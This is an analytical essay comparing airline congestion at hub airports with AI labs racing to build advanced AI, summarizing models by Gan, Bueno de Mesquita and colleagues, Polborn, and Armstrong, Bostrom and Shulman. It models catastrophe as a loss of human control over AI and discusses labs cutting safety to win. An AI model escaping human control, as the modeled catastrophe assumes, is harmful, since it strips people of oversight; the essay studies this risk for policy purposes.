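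Ater (2010), in *Internalization of Congestion at U.S. Hub Airports*, thought that earlier researchers had missed the effect because they mixed busy and quiet periods. An airline has little reason to limit its flights when the runway is half empty. He therefore studied only banks, which are groups of flights that a hub airline schedules close together so that passengers can change planes. His sample covered 16 hub airports in October 2000. One of Delta's departing banks at Cincinnati, for example, ran from 8:31 to 9:16 a.m.

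The hub airline faces more competition in some banks than in others. Ater found that banks were longer where the hub airline had more of the flights. A one-standard-deviation increase in a bank's concentration made a departing bank 5.6 minutes longer and an arriving bank 7.7 minutes longer. If an airline has 30 departures in a half-hour bank, 5.6 more minutes mean one takeoff every 71 seconds instead of every 60. The longer banks had shorter queues, which saved each departing flight 0.4 minutes and each arriving flight 0.75 minutes.

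Ater's results are the best evidence for internalization because he looked where queues form and measured how long planes spent in them. They also show how an airline could limit congestion without cutting flights, since he compared banks with the same number of flights. The difference between arrivals and departures also makes sense, because a plane burns more fuel circling before landing than waiting on the ground, which gives an airline more reason to spread out its arrivals.

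There are two reasons for caution. First, a bank's concentration may depend on demand at that hour, which also affects delay. Ater tried to correct for this by predicting concentration from how airport gates were divided among airlines, but that works only if the division of gates affects a bank's length solely through concentration. In his 2007 draft, which didn't make this correction for bank length, more concentrated departing banks were typically shorter, the opposite of his later result. Second, an airline with little competition can make connecting passengers wait longer with less risk of losing them, so a long bank isn't proof that the airline was trying to shorten the queue.

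Some airlines have voluntarily spread out their hub flights. American did so at Dallas in 2002, followed in 2005 by Delta at Atlanta and US Airways at Philadelphia and Charlotte. Rupp suggests that long delays and the time planes spent idle at the gate may have persuaded them. If so, the airlines did respond to congestion they had caused themselves, but only after years of flying in crowded peaks.

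### Crowding the peak to keep rivals out

A hub airline might also want its peak hours to be congested. If the runway is full at 8 a.m., a rival's new flight at that hour will have long delays, so the rival may not add it. The hub airline's planes wait in the same queue, but it keeps passengers it would otherwise have lost.

In *Congesting the commons*, Molnar (2013) tested this idea. He used an engineering model of runway capacity to estimate how much delay one more flight would cause at different times. Because congestion depends on an airline's own schedule, he studied how airlines react to it using changes they don't control, such as rivals' schedules and weather that reduces runway capacity. He found that airlines weigh congestion against good connections and the times passengers prefer. At hubs, however, the benefit of deterring rivals outweighed the harm from added congestion, and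 this effect was larger at times more valuable to competitors.

Bilotkach and Lakew doubt a related theory, in which a dominant airline schedules first and fills the peak before smaller airlines can respond. This works only if the airline can't later change its schedule, but airlines usually redo their schedules about twice a year. Rivals could add flights and wait for the hub airline to give up some of its peak flights. This objection to the theory doesn't explain why Molnar found more crowding at the times rivals value most.

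Molnar's finding is the least encouraging of the airport findings for the argument that market concentration would make AI developers take the risks of racing into account. In his account, airlines know that congestion hurts them but add to it anyway to protect their position. A large lab that feared losing its lead could likewise hurry despite understanding the risk.

### Brazil, Europe and newer American data

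Evidence from outside the United States supports internalization more strongly. Bilotkach and Lakew report that Bendinelli and colleagues (2016) found signs of internalization in Brazil when they studied how a low-cost airline's entry affected delays. Entry is a useful case because it changes the number of competitors at an airport while leaving much else the same. Santos and Robin (2010) found some evidence of internalization at European airports between 2000 and 2004.

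Differences in network type may explain some of the conflicting results. Fageda and Flores-Fillol (2016) suggest that airlines that fly directly between most of their cities are more inclined to internalize congestion than airlines that send passengers through a hub. An airline without connections to protect loses less when it moves a flight out of the peak. Most American tests concern hubs, where an airline has the most to lose by limiting its peak flights.

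Bilotkach and Lakew also followed 232 American airports from 1993 to 2009, comparing each with itself over time. At the largest airports, a 10 percent rise in the HHI was associated with about 2.5 percent more flights arriving late. Delays at large and medium-sized airports became less variable as the HHI rose, which suggests fewer very long ones. The average length of a delay didn't change by a statistically reliable amount.

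They count one other result in favour of internalization. As concentration rose, airlines attributed a larger share of delay minutes to causes outside their control, and a slightly smaller share to their own operations and late incoming planes. But the category for airlines' own operations covers mainly staffing and maintenance. Airlines report delays from heavy traffic separately, under the national airspace system, and that share rose a little. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether airlines limited their flights to reduce runway congestion.

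### What it would mean for tolls

This long dispute may matter less than it seems to an airport that wants to charge for congestion. Morrison and Winston found a small gap between share-based tolls and a single toll for everyone, and it stayed at $0.2 billion to $0.3 billion a year when they changed their assumption about how strongly passengers respond to prices.

Individual airports differ widely from the average. At Los Angeles, where no airline dominated, the single toll would bring $101.7 million a year out of a possible $102.2 million. At Minneapolis–St. Paul, a Northwest hub, it would bring $101 million out of $125.4 million, a loss of almost a fifth. Daniel and Harback (2009), in *Pricing the major US hub airports*, also found that tolls would bring substantial gains whether or not airlines internalize delay, but warned that charging airlines for delay they already take into account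 "would be a costly mistake".

Whether airlines internalize delay matters more for judging how well they manage without tolls. Morrison and Winston estimate that the best tolls would yield a gain of $2.7 billion a year if airlines account for the delay they cause their own flights, and $4 billion if they ignore it. How well firms manage without a charge is also the more important question for AI, because hardly anyone proposes charging labs according to their market share, while some people hope that large labs will restrain themselves.

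### Size and reliability

Studies that link concentration to less delay find small effects. Mayer and Sinai's figures imply that going from an average airport to one with a single airline would save one to four minutes per flight at each end of the trip. The average flight took 30 minutes longer than the fastest. About half of those 30 minutes passed in the air, where wind and weather explain much of the difference, so the saving is a larger share of the delay airlines could reduce than of the full 30 minutes. Ater's savings are under a minute, though for a smaller change in concentration. Bilotkach and Lakew think the effects they found are too small to justify giving dominant airlines a lower toll.

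The direction of the effect is also uncertain. It changes with the year, the measure of delay, and whether researchers compare airports with one another or track each airport over time. Bilotkach and Lakew, whose own results are mixed, judge that the published studies lean towards internalization. That seems fair as a count of studies, but a count gives a test on 25 airports the same weight as much larger tests.

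Even a reliable link between concentration and shorter delays wouldn't show that airlines were taking into account the delays they cause their own flights. A dominant airline may fly less to keep its fares high, which could also shorten delays, and Mayer and Sinai didn't hold the number of flights constant. These comparisons also measure only minutes of delay. Estimating what share of the delays it causes an airline takes into account requires a model of how it would have scheduled its flights if it had ignored them.

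Hub airlines probably take some account of the queues they cause, mostly by spreading flights out within a busy period, but connections and competition often seem to matter more to them. None of the tests shows that an airline with 70 percent of the flights acts as though it bore 70 percent of the delay. The argument that a large AI lab would take into account its full share of the harm from a catastrophe therefore rests on theory, as does the original argument about airlines.

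## How a lab weighs shared catastrophe against arriving first

Gan's November 2026 model is the closest counterpart to the airport model in the AI literature. In it, a few equal labs each choose how fast to develop AI. Gan separates the catastrophe risk the labs share from the prize they compete for, so readers can see how much each factor contributes to racing.

### How speed affects the danger

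The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among research on stronger models, safety research and serving customers. Safety research always gets 5 percent. The lab chooses its "research share", the part that goes to stronger models, and keeps it fixed throughout the race.

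A lab with a research share of 50 percent gets through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Cutting the share to 25 percent adds only about four months, because research has diminishing returns and because computing power doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more of it by the later stages.

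The catastrophe is a loss of human control over AI. Each month that a capable model is in use adds danger, and so does each step to a more capable one. Safety knowledge reduces both kinds of danger but takes time to accumulate. In Gan's main numbers, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 percent. A lab that slows down spends more months exposed at each stage, but the safety knowledge it gains beforehand usually outweighs the added exposure. If time brought no new safety knowledge, slowing down would only add danger, and even a monopoly would have no reason to do it.

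Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as the cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a hazard of 0.01 means a chance of about 1 percent, and the 75 percent case has a hazard of 1.39. A lab deciding whether to slow down considers how much another month of delay would reduce *H*, which Gan calls the value of a month, *V*. At a research share of 50 percent, *V* is 0.083, written here as 8.3 percent. *V* falls as labs slow down, so at some point another month is no longer worth the wait. A lab's hurdle is the smallest reduction in *H* for which it would still accept another month. A lab with a high hurdle stops adding delay sooner and so develops faster.

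### What a month of delay must save

Start with a common rule that makes every lab a month slower. All their profits arrive a month later, which reduces their value by the monthly discount rate *r*. Gan sets *r* at 0.25 percent, or 3 percent a year. No lab gains or loses position, so the delay is worthwhile for the labs as a group if

*V* ≥ *r*.

This is their joint-profit optimum, which leaves out harm to everyone else. A monopoly would make the same choice.

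Now suppose that one of *N* labs considers slowing down alone, and that speed has no effect on who wins the prize. Waiting a month still costs the lab *r*. But in Gan's main version each lab's project creates 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so a month's delay at one lab removes only *V*/*N*. The lab waits if *V*/*N* ≥ *r*, which is the same as

*V* ≥ *Nr*.

The prize raises the hurdle further. Let Π be the value of the prize and *B* the value that each of the *N* labs has even without it. The prize's share of everything the labs could lose is π = Π/(Π + *NB*). Gan sets π at one half for three labs, which makes the prize worth three times *B*. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ (kappa) measures how strongly the market rewards arriving early. At Gan's main value for κ, 0.075 a month, a one-year lead multiplies the odds by 2.5, and a lab a year ahead of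 two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of the prize instead of one third.

When the labs are level, each has a 1/*N* chance of winning. A month's delay lowers one lab's chance by κ × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*). Multiplying by Π gives the expected loss, and dividing by the lab's expected value, *B* + Π/*N*, turns it into a proportion, κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. The lab therefore waits only if

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*,

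and multiplying both sides by *N* gives Gan's hurdle for a racing lab:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

For three labs under a common rule, the safety gain needed to justify a month of delay is 0.25 percent. It rises to 0.75 percent when the labs share the hazard but don't compete to arrive first, and to 8.25 percent when they share the hazard and compete. A racing lab therefore needs 33 times as much safety from a month of delay as the labs would need if they decided together.

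### Where labs resemble airlines, and where they don't

The fraction 1/*N* corresponds to an airline's share of the flights. Suppose three labs are worth $100 billion each, and one of them could finish sooner by adding one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three. The expected loss is $3 billion, but the lab that hurries bears only $1 billion of it, so it will hurry if finishing sooner is worth more than $1 billion to it. The hazard externality is the $2 billion that the lab ignores. This is two thirds of the expected loss, the same fraction of the damage that each of three equal airlines ignores.

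The term κ(*N* − 1)π has no counterpart in the congestion formula. In Brueckner's model, the rival's flights affect an airline's profit only by lengthening the queue. In Gan's contest, a lab can raise its odds of winning only by lowering the other labs' odds, so if every lab arrived a month sooner, no lab's odds would change.

Airlines also compete for position, which the congestion formula leaves out. Vaze and Barnhart (2010), in *Price of Airline Frequency Competition*, explain that airlines add flights on a route to win passengers from one another. Under a formula common in the industry, an airline with 60 percent of the flights on a two-airline route attracts about 65 percent of the passengers. If both airlines double their flights, their shares stay the same and the airports are more crowded. They also cite a newer study in which passengers were proportional to flights, which would weaken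 this motive but not remove it. The share rule may therefore overstate the restraint of large airlines as well as large labs.

### From four labs to one

The table shows the results of Gan's formula for different numbers of labs, with *B*, Π and κ held constant. The first four columns of figures are in percent per month, and the hurdle is the sum of the three columns before it.

| Labs | Discounting | Hazard externality | Contest | Hurdle | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
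|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Fewer labs means less risk here, but most of the reduction comes at the last step, from two labs to one. Labs slow down mainly because they have fewer rivals to beat. When the number of labs falls from three to two, the hurdle drops by 3.25 points, and the hazard externality accounts for only 0.25 of them. Very little of the change comes from each lab bearing more of the damage, which is how concentration helps at an airport.

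The monopoly's 69 months also depend on nobody else catching up. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. If the labs can delay by at most 12 months, Gan's best common rule gives a 30-month takeoff and a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. A monopoly with the same limit would do no better, so its chance of catastrophe would be only 6 percentage points lower than that of two racing labs.

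The table depends, too, on how dangerous each project is. Because each lab's project creates 1/*N* of the hazard, going from three labs to two makes each remaining project half again as dangerous. This keeps the industry's total danger at a given speed constant, which is useful for isolating the labs' incentives, but it also gives each lab an extra reason to slow down. Gan therefore tries a version in which a project is equally dangerous however many others there are. If each creates a third of the original hazard, the hurdle becomes

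*V* ≥ 3*r* + 3κ(1 − 1/*N*)π.

Without the contest this is 3*r* for any number of labs, so having fewer rivals doesn't make a lab more careful. This is a gap in the comparison with airports. An airline with more flights loses more when it lengthens the queue, but it earns the same revenue from one extra flight. A lab with twice as much value to protect loses twice as much in a catastrophe, but it also loses twice as much from a month's delay. The two effects cancel, so having more to lose doesn't make the lab slow down.

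With the contest included, the hurdle in this version is 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.25 percent for three and 8.0 percent for four, so two labs would race almost as hard as three. In Gan's calculations, the total risk still rises with each added lab from one to five, because more projects could go wrong. Other models of the race give different results for the number of labs. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), consolidation improves welfare in some environments.

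### How much of the race each force explains

Gan separates the two forces by removing one at a time from the three-lab race. The table gives the chance of catastrophe in each case.

| | Each lab counts a third of the hazard it adds | Each lab counts all of the hazard it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Speed helps to win the prize | 75% | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect the prize | 12% | 6% |

A common rule would lower the risk by 69 points, from 75 to 6 percent. The contest's share of that reduction depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 points, or 91 percent of the reduction. If each lab first has to count all the hazard it adds, the risk falls from 75 to 33 percent with the contest still in place, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for the remaining 39 percent of the reduction. Gan averages the two orders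 and attributes 65 percent to the contest.

The order matters because the two effects multiply. A month's lead is worth 2.75 percent of a lab's value, of which 2.5 points come from the prize. Ignoring two thirds of the hazard is equivalent to tripling that gain, so the hurdle rises to 8.25 percent. Without the contest, a month is worth only 0.25 percent, and tripling it raises the hurdle to just 0.75 percent. Labs that disregard one another's losses are therefore most dangerous when they have a strong reason to hurry.

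This is more encouraging for internalization than the 91 percent figure, because anything that made labs bear more of the hazard could lower the risk substantially even while they kept competing. But a risk of one third is still more than five times the risk under a common rule.

Gan also calculates that the contest accounts for 94 percent of the difference between the racing hurdle and the common-rule hurdle. As Gan acknowledges, this figure is not very informative, because Gan chose κ so that three racing labs would have a research share of 50 percent. The contest therefore has to account for whatever discounting and the hazard externality can't explain.

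### If catastrophe is less likely

Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, close to some forecasters' estimates of the chance of an AI takeover this century. A common rule would lower this to about 4 percent. Removing the contest first now closes 69 percent of the gap, and removing it last closes 20 percent. On average the contest accounts for 44 percent of the gap, and the hazard externality accounts for the rest.

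In the 25 percent version, the contest matters less because labs that fear catastrophe less need less incentive to hurry. The racing hurdle that fits a 50 percent research share is only 1.7 percent a month. The implied κ is about 0.01, so a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.12, compared with 2.5 in the 75 percent version. Gan has no direct measurement of how much a lead is worth in the real market.

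If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, the labs in the model race even without a contest. At 10 percent, the value of a month at a 50 percent research share is 0.63 percent. That is above the 0.25 percent that a common rule requires, so the labs would be better off slowing down together. But it is below the 0.75 percent that each of three separate labs requires even without a contest, so none would slow down alone. Surveys of AI researchers cited by Gan report median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than for AI in general. The analogy with airports therefore works best for people who think a catastrophe fairly unlikely, and these people also see the least risk to remove.

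### When one lab slows down alone

A safety-minded lab might hope to slow the industry by setting an example. Gan tests this by holding one of the three labs at a low research share and letting the other two respond.

| Restrained lab's research share | Research share of each other lab | Risk with one lab restrained | Risk with the same limit on all three | Part of the common rule's gain achieved |
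|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Even a lab that almost stops gets only 27 percent of the benefit of a common rule. Most of that comes from slowing its own project. If the other two labs had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would still have fallen from 75 to about 61 percent. Their slowdown lowers it further, to 57 percent. The restrained lab arrives about four years after its rivals, and by Gan's contest formula its chance of winning the prize falls from one third to about 1 percent.

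When one lab slows down, its rivals don't always do the same. They become more likely to win, which can make a further month of lead worth either more or less to them. If the labs are moving at nearly equal speeds, the rivals slow down when the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times *B*. This always holds with two labs. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times *B*. In Gan's main numbers it is worth exactly that, so a small cut in speed by one lab gets no response. With four, it must be worth more than eight times *B*. Restraint is therefore more likely to spread when there are fewer labs, and this advantage of concentration doesn't depend on how much of the catastrophe each lab would bear.

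Without enforcement, a pledge by all three labs would have the same weakness as one lab setting an example. At the common rule's pace, another month of delay removes only 0.25 percent of hazard, far less than a racing lab would need to justify waiting, so each lab would gain by speeding up again. The White House Accord doesn't limit speed, so it leaves this incentive in place.

### If labs published every finding at once

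Gan finds that, besides a common rule, one other arrangement removes both distortions, which is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. All labs then work from the same frontier and arrive together, so none can get ahead and each has a 1/*N* chance of the prize whatever it does.

Publication also removes the hazard externality. In the ordinary race, a lab that does more research keeps the whole gain in time while adding 1/*N* of the industry's hazard. When labs share findings, its research speeds up everyone a little, so it gets only 1/*N* of the gain in time. Its hurdle falls from *Nr* to *r*, and the labs together choose the same pace as under a common rule, because each gains less from hurrying even though it bears no more of the damage than before.

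The AI Futures Project uses similar reasoning in proposing that labs publish the results and most of the code from a required amount of safety research. A lab that secretly used the computing power meant for this research to build stronger models would pay for all of it while "sharing the benefits with all of its competitors".

Actual publication would fall short of Gan's ideal. If labs published after a delay, each would have a head start for the length of the delay, and any research they kept private would bring back part of the race. Foreign rivals could also use the findings, a possibility Gan leaves out. Releasing open-weight models would not be enough either, because a model's parameters don't reveal everything the lab learned in building it. The only catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of control, so the result doesn't cover possible misuse of what the labs publish.

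### How much depends on the assumed numbers

The AI Futures Project offered its figures of 18 months, 75 percent and three companies "for the sake of example" and said it was "highly uncertain about takeoff speed". Gan also presents the results as a scenario. The exact risks in the tables are therefore much less reliable than the formula for the hurdle.

Gan's estimate of the value of waiting rests on an especially weak assumption. In the AI Futures Project's example, outside assessors estimate each company's risk, the government caps it, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 40 percent. Gan treats this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to calculate how quickly safety knowledge grows. But the proposal also encourages companies to use safer designs and monitor their models more closely. If these measures account for some of the drop, waiting alone reduces the risk less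 than Gan assumes. If safety knowledge grew at three quarters of Gan's rate, three labs would race as fast as they could, and the chance of catastrophe would be 89 percent. At half the rate, Gan found no outcome in which all three labs settle on the same speed.

The assumed research share matters less. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion paper (Gan 2026), compares it with estimates for real companies. OpenAI spent about three quarters of its computing budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, while Anthropic spent about 60 percent in 2025. Raising the assumed share for three racing labs from 50 to 75 percent would raise their risk from 75 to 79 percent, and removing the contest first would still close 92 percent of the gap.

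A larger omission is that labs can't choose how much computing power to put into safety. Gan has to fix the amount because customers bring in no revenue in the racing model, so labs would otherwise move all of the customers' computing power into safety research. When Gan requires every lab to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, the labs raise their research share to 75 percent, the most they can, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. A common rule with the same safety share would lower it to 4 percent.

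In the companion paper, a regulator chooses how much computing power a single lab devotes to safety. Diverting computing power from customers to safety, mostly early in the takeoff period, cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any model, about the same reduction as going from three racing labs to two. But this lab has no profit motive or active rivals, so the result doesn't show whether labs in a concentrated industry would choose to devote more to safety. Anyone arguing for concentration needs to answer that question, because a lab that took more of the risk into account might respond by taking more care instead of slowing down.

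Labs in the racing model also can't change their pace. They might prefer to start fast and slow down near the end, since three quarters of the danger in an 18-month takeoff comes in the last three months. The AI Futures Project similarly criticizes fixed limits on research computing because they add most of their extra time at low capability levels, where it is least useful. The labs in the model also can't watch one another and react, unlike the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which do so after a lag.

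Finally, the model doesn't fit short takeoffs. If the full-speed takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ leads three labs to settle on a 50 percent research share. The same total danger is packed into fewer months, so each month at a given stage is riskier and labs have more reason to hurry through it. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals chose 50 percent would do better to almost stop or to go as fast as possible. Takeoffs this short are realistic, because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts run from 9 to 18 months. If κ instead stays at 0.075, labs facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff race at full speed, with a research share of 95 percent. Removing the contest first still closes 91 or 92 percent of the gap, about the same as in the 18-month case.

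## Whether one more lab raises or lowers the risk

In Gan's main calculation, each added lab makes the others race harder. Economists with different assumptions disagree about whether more labs raise the risk. Some find that five labs are more dangerous than two, while one finds that ten can be safer than two. They agree more about a single developer, which they find safest because it has no rivals to beat.

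### Dividing the same resources among more labs

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which helps prevent a catastrophe. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

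A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a fixed pool of money is split equally among the labs. If they spent all of it on speed, AGI would arrive in a year on average. The first lab to build AGI causes a catastrophe with a probability equal to the fraction of its budget that it spent on speed, so spending 20 percent on speed means a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Every lab loses 100 in a catastrophe, a lab that wins safely gains 100, and labs discount the future by 5 percent a year. The results below assume that each lab makes its best choice given what the others do.

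| Labs | Budget spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Average wait for AGI | Expected value of AGI to each lab when it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 8.6 years | 77 |
| 2 | 21% | 4.7 years | 18 |
| 3 | 25% | 4.0 years | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | 3.7 years | −8 |
| 5 | 28% | 3.6 years | −13 |

A lab that finishes today wins the whole prize if its AI is safe, while a lab still in the race has only a one-in-*N* chance of winning. Staying in the race is worth less when there are more labs, so each lab has more reason to finish quickly.

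The last column shows what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the critical market size, the number of firms above which each firm expects to lose rather than gain from the arrival of AGI. Above that number, a firm's chance of winning the prize no longer makes up for the chance of catastrophe, yet the firms keep racing. In the example, the critical size is three labs.

A lab can't avoid the catastrophe by dropping out, so racing can be rational even when its expected value is negative. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". If one of the five labs in the example quit while the others carried on as before, the present value of its expected loss would rise from 11 to 23, because it would still face the others' 28 percent chance of catastrophe and would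 have given up its own chance of winning.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each lab more money and chips always brings AGI sooner, but makes it safer below the critical size and more dangerous above it. In the example, doubling every lab's budget lowers the chance of catastrophe from 21.4 to 20.8 percent with two labs, but raises it from 27.8 to 28.2 percent with five.

The direction changes because a bigger budget speeds up the whole race. With two labs, the race has a positive expected value for each lab, so speeding it up makes a lab's place in it more valuable and gives the lab less reason to gamble on finishing at once. With five labs, speeding up the race brings an expected loss closer, so each lab is keener to at least win the prize. The effect is small in this example, much smaller than that of the number of labs, but it means a limit on computing power could backfire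 in an industry with very few labs. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

### When rivals follow a careful lab

A lab in this model can gain by committing to more safety if its rivals believe the commitment. If one of the two labs in the example cuts its spending on speed from 21.4 to 17 percent of its budget, the other cuts its own to 20.2 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 18.7 percent. The committed lab gains about 4 percent. Its rival gains a third, because the race is safer and it is more likely to win.

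The rival slows down because a safer race is worth staying in longer. In Gan's model, by contrast, rivals may not slow down once there are more than two labs. In both models, a lab's promise to slow down has to be binding, because otherwise it would do better to speed up again after its rival had slowed down.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some environments, even though it adds a competitor. UChicago Harris describes a government-sponsored lab that puts safety before speed, offers a safer route to AGI, and encourages private labs to take more care. One more lab can therefore lower the risk if it is more cautious than those already racing.

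The model also implies that AI companies may have a self-interested reason to call for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support common rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety, and not only out of public spirit. A lab that expects the race to leave it worse off would want a rule that slows everyone, but would still have no reason to stop alone.

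### When the least careful lab sets the risk

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), written a year earlier by one of the same three economists, reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, moving from one lab to two creates the danger, but adding a third lab or a tenth reduces it.

Each lab in this model decides how tightly to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI more powerful and so more likely to win the contest. But if any lab's AI exceeds an unknown limit on power, which is the same for every lab, it destroys them all. The chance of catastrophe therefore depends only on the lab with the loosest restrictions.

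This gives a careful lab no reason to stay careful, because once a rival has gone further, the lab can loosen its own restrictions to the rival's level and improve its odds without adding any danger. All labs end up equally reckless, at a level set by the lab that most wants to win. Polborn assumes that they settle on the safest level at which no lab would go further alone. A worse outcome is also possible, in which every lab drops all restrictions because restraint by only one would protect nobody.

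If *x* is a lab's looseness, its chance of winning is *x*ᵃ divided by the sum of *x*ᵃ over all labs. The contest sensitivity *a* measures how much a stronger AI helps. At *a* = 3, a lab whose AI is 10 percent stronger than its only rival's has a 57 percent chance of winning. A lab's payoff is −1 in a catastrophe, 0 if it loses the contest, and *v* if it wins. Polborn's example sets *v* at 0.1, so catastrophe is ten times as bad for a lab as winning is good.

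If *N* labs are evenly matched and one loosens its restrictions by 1 percent, its chance of winning rises by *a*(*N* − 1)/*N*² percentage points. This gain shrinks as the number of rivals grows, because a slight edge over each of many rivals rarely decides who wins. At *a* = 3, the gain is 0.75 percentage points against one rival, 0.67 against two and 0.27 against nine.

The harm from loosening hardly changes with the number of labs. In the example, the chance of catastrophe *P* rises in proportion to *x*, and a catastrophe costs the lab 1 plus its expected prize of *v*/*N*. The lab stops loosening when the gain, which it enjoys only if it survives, equals the harm:

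(1 − *P*) × *av*(*N* − 1)/*N*² = *P* × (1 + *v*/*N*).

Solving for *P* gives Polborn's formula,

*P* = 1 / [1 + *N*²(1 + *v*/*N*) / ((*N* − 1)*av*)].

With two labs, *P* = 1/(1 + 4 × 1.05/0.3) = 1/15, or 6.7 percent. It falls to 6.1 percent with three labs and 2.6 percent with ten. If the contest is ten times as sensitive, *P* is 42 percent with two labs and 21 percent with ten. A single lab would win whatever it did, so relaxing safety would add danger without any benefit to the lab. It would choose the safest level, and in this example its risk would be practically zero.

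The result differs from the result for airport congestion because a lab's own loss doesn't shrink when there are more labs. In Polborn's model, each lab loses everything in a catastrophe, whether it has one rival or nine. The total harm it ignores grows with the number of rivals, but that doesn't affect its decision.

### How secure is the result that ten labs are safer than two?

Polborn proves that two competitors are the worst case only if *v* is at most 1. At *v* = 1, a lab would accept a coin toss between winning and catastrophe. Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse it, which is reasonable if the catastrophe includes their own death. But a company that counts only its commercial value could have a *v* above 1. In Gan's main numbers, the prize is worth three times what a lab has without it, which corresponds to *v* = 3.

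The assumption that all labs share one limit matters even more. It means that if one lab's AI is safe at a given strength, every other lab's AI is safe at that strength too. If each lab's AI instead has its own independent chance of causing a catastrophe, the formula still gives the risk from one lab, because the balance between gain and harm is the same for each. But the total risk is now the chance that at least one lab's AI causes a catastrophe.

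| Labs | *v* = 0.1, one limit for all | *v* = 0.1, separate risks: each lab | *v* = 0.1, separate risks: total | *v* = 3, one limit for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 12.9% | 47% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 17.1% | 50% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 20.5% | 47% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 23.2% | 38% |

With separate risks, each lab is more careful when it has more rivals, but the total risk rises because more labs could fail. Gan finds the same pattern in some cases. With the larger prize and a common limit, the risk is highest with three labs and about the same with five as with two.

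Real risks probably lie between these two versions. Labs use similar methods, so an unknown flaw in those methods could affect all of them. But one lab can make a mistake in training or security that the others avoid. The case for having many competitors gets weaker as more of the danger comes from such separate mistakes.

The labs' attitudes can matter more than their number. Suppose ten labs value winning at 0.1 and an eleventh joins them. If the newcomer also values winning at 0.1, the risk under Polborn's formula is 2.4 percent, slightly below the earlier 2.6 percent. If it values winning at 0.5, the risk rises to 10.6 percent, because every lab matches the most eager one. A merger would do little good if it combined two careful labs and left out the reckless one.

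### When only the winner's precautions count

Both of these models derive from a simpler one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the safety level the winner chose, and the losers' safety levels have no effect on it.

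A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. The other main quantity is enmity, *e*. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind if a rival succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; they know only their own; or they know everyone's. The table shows results from the paper's formulas with enmity set at 0.5.

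| What teams know | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 19% | 44% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of overtaking the leader by the same amount whether it has one rival or four. But the lower safety matters only if that team wins, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five. Each team therefore has less reason to be careful as the number of teams grows. This resembles the airport share rule, though here 1/*N* is the chance that a team wins and its safety level matters.

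The exception is a race that depends mostly on skill, in which teams know only their own capability. At μ = 5, each of two teams cuts corners if its capability is below 1.5. The winner has cut corners only if both teams are below 1.5, which happens 9 percent of the time. With five teams, the pressure is greater and any team below 3 cuts corners, but all five are below 3 only 8 percent of the time. Winners that cut corners are also closer to full safety on average, so the total risk falls.

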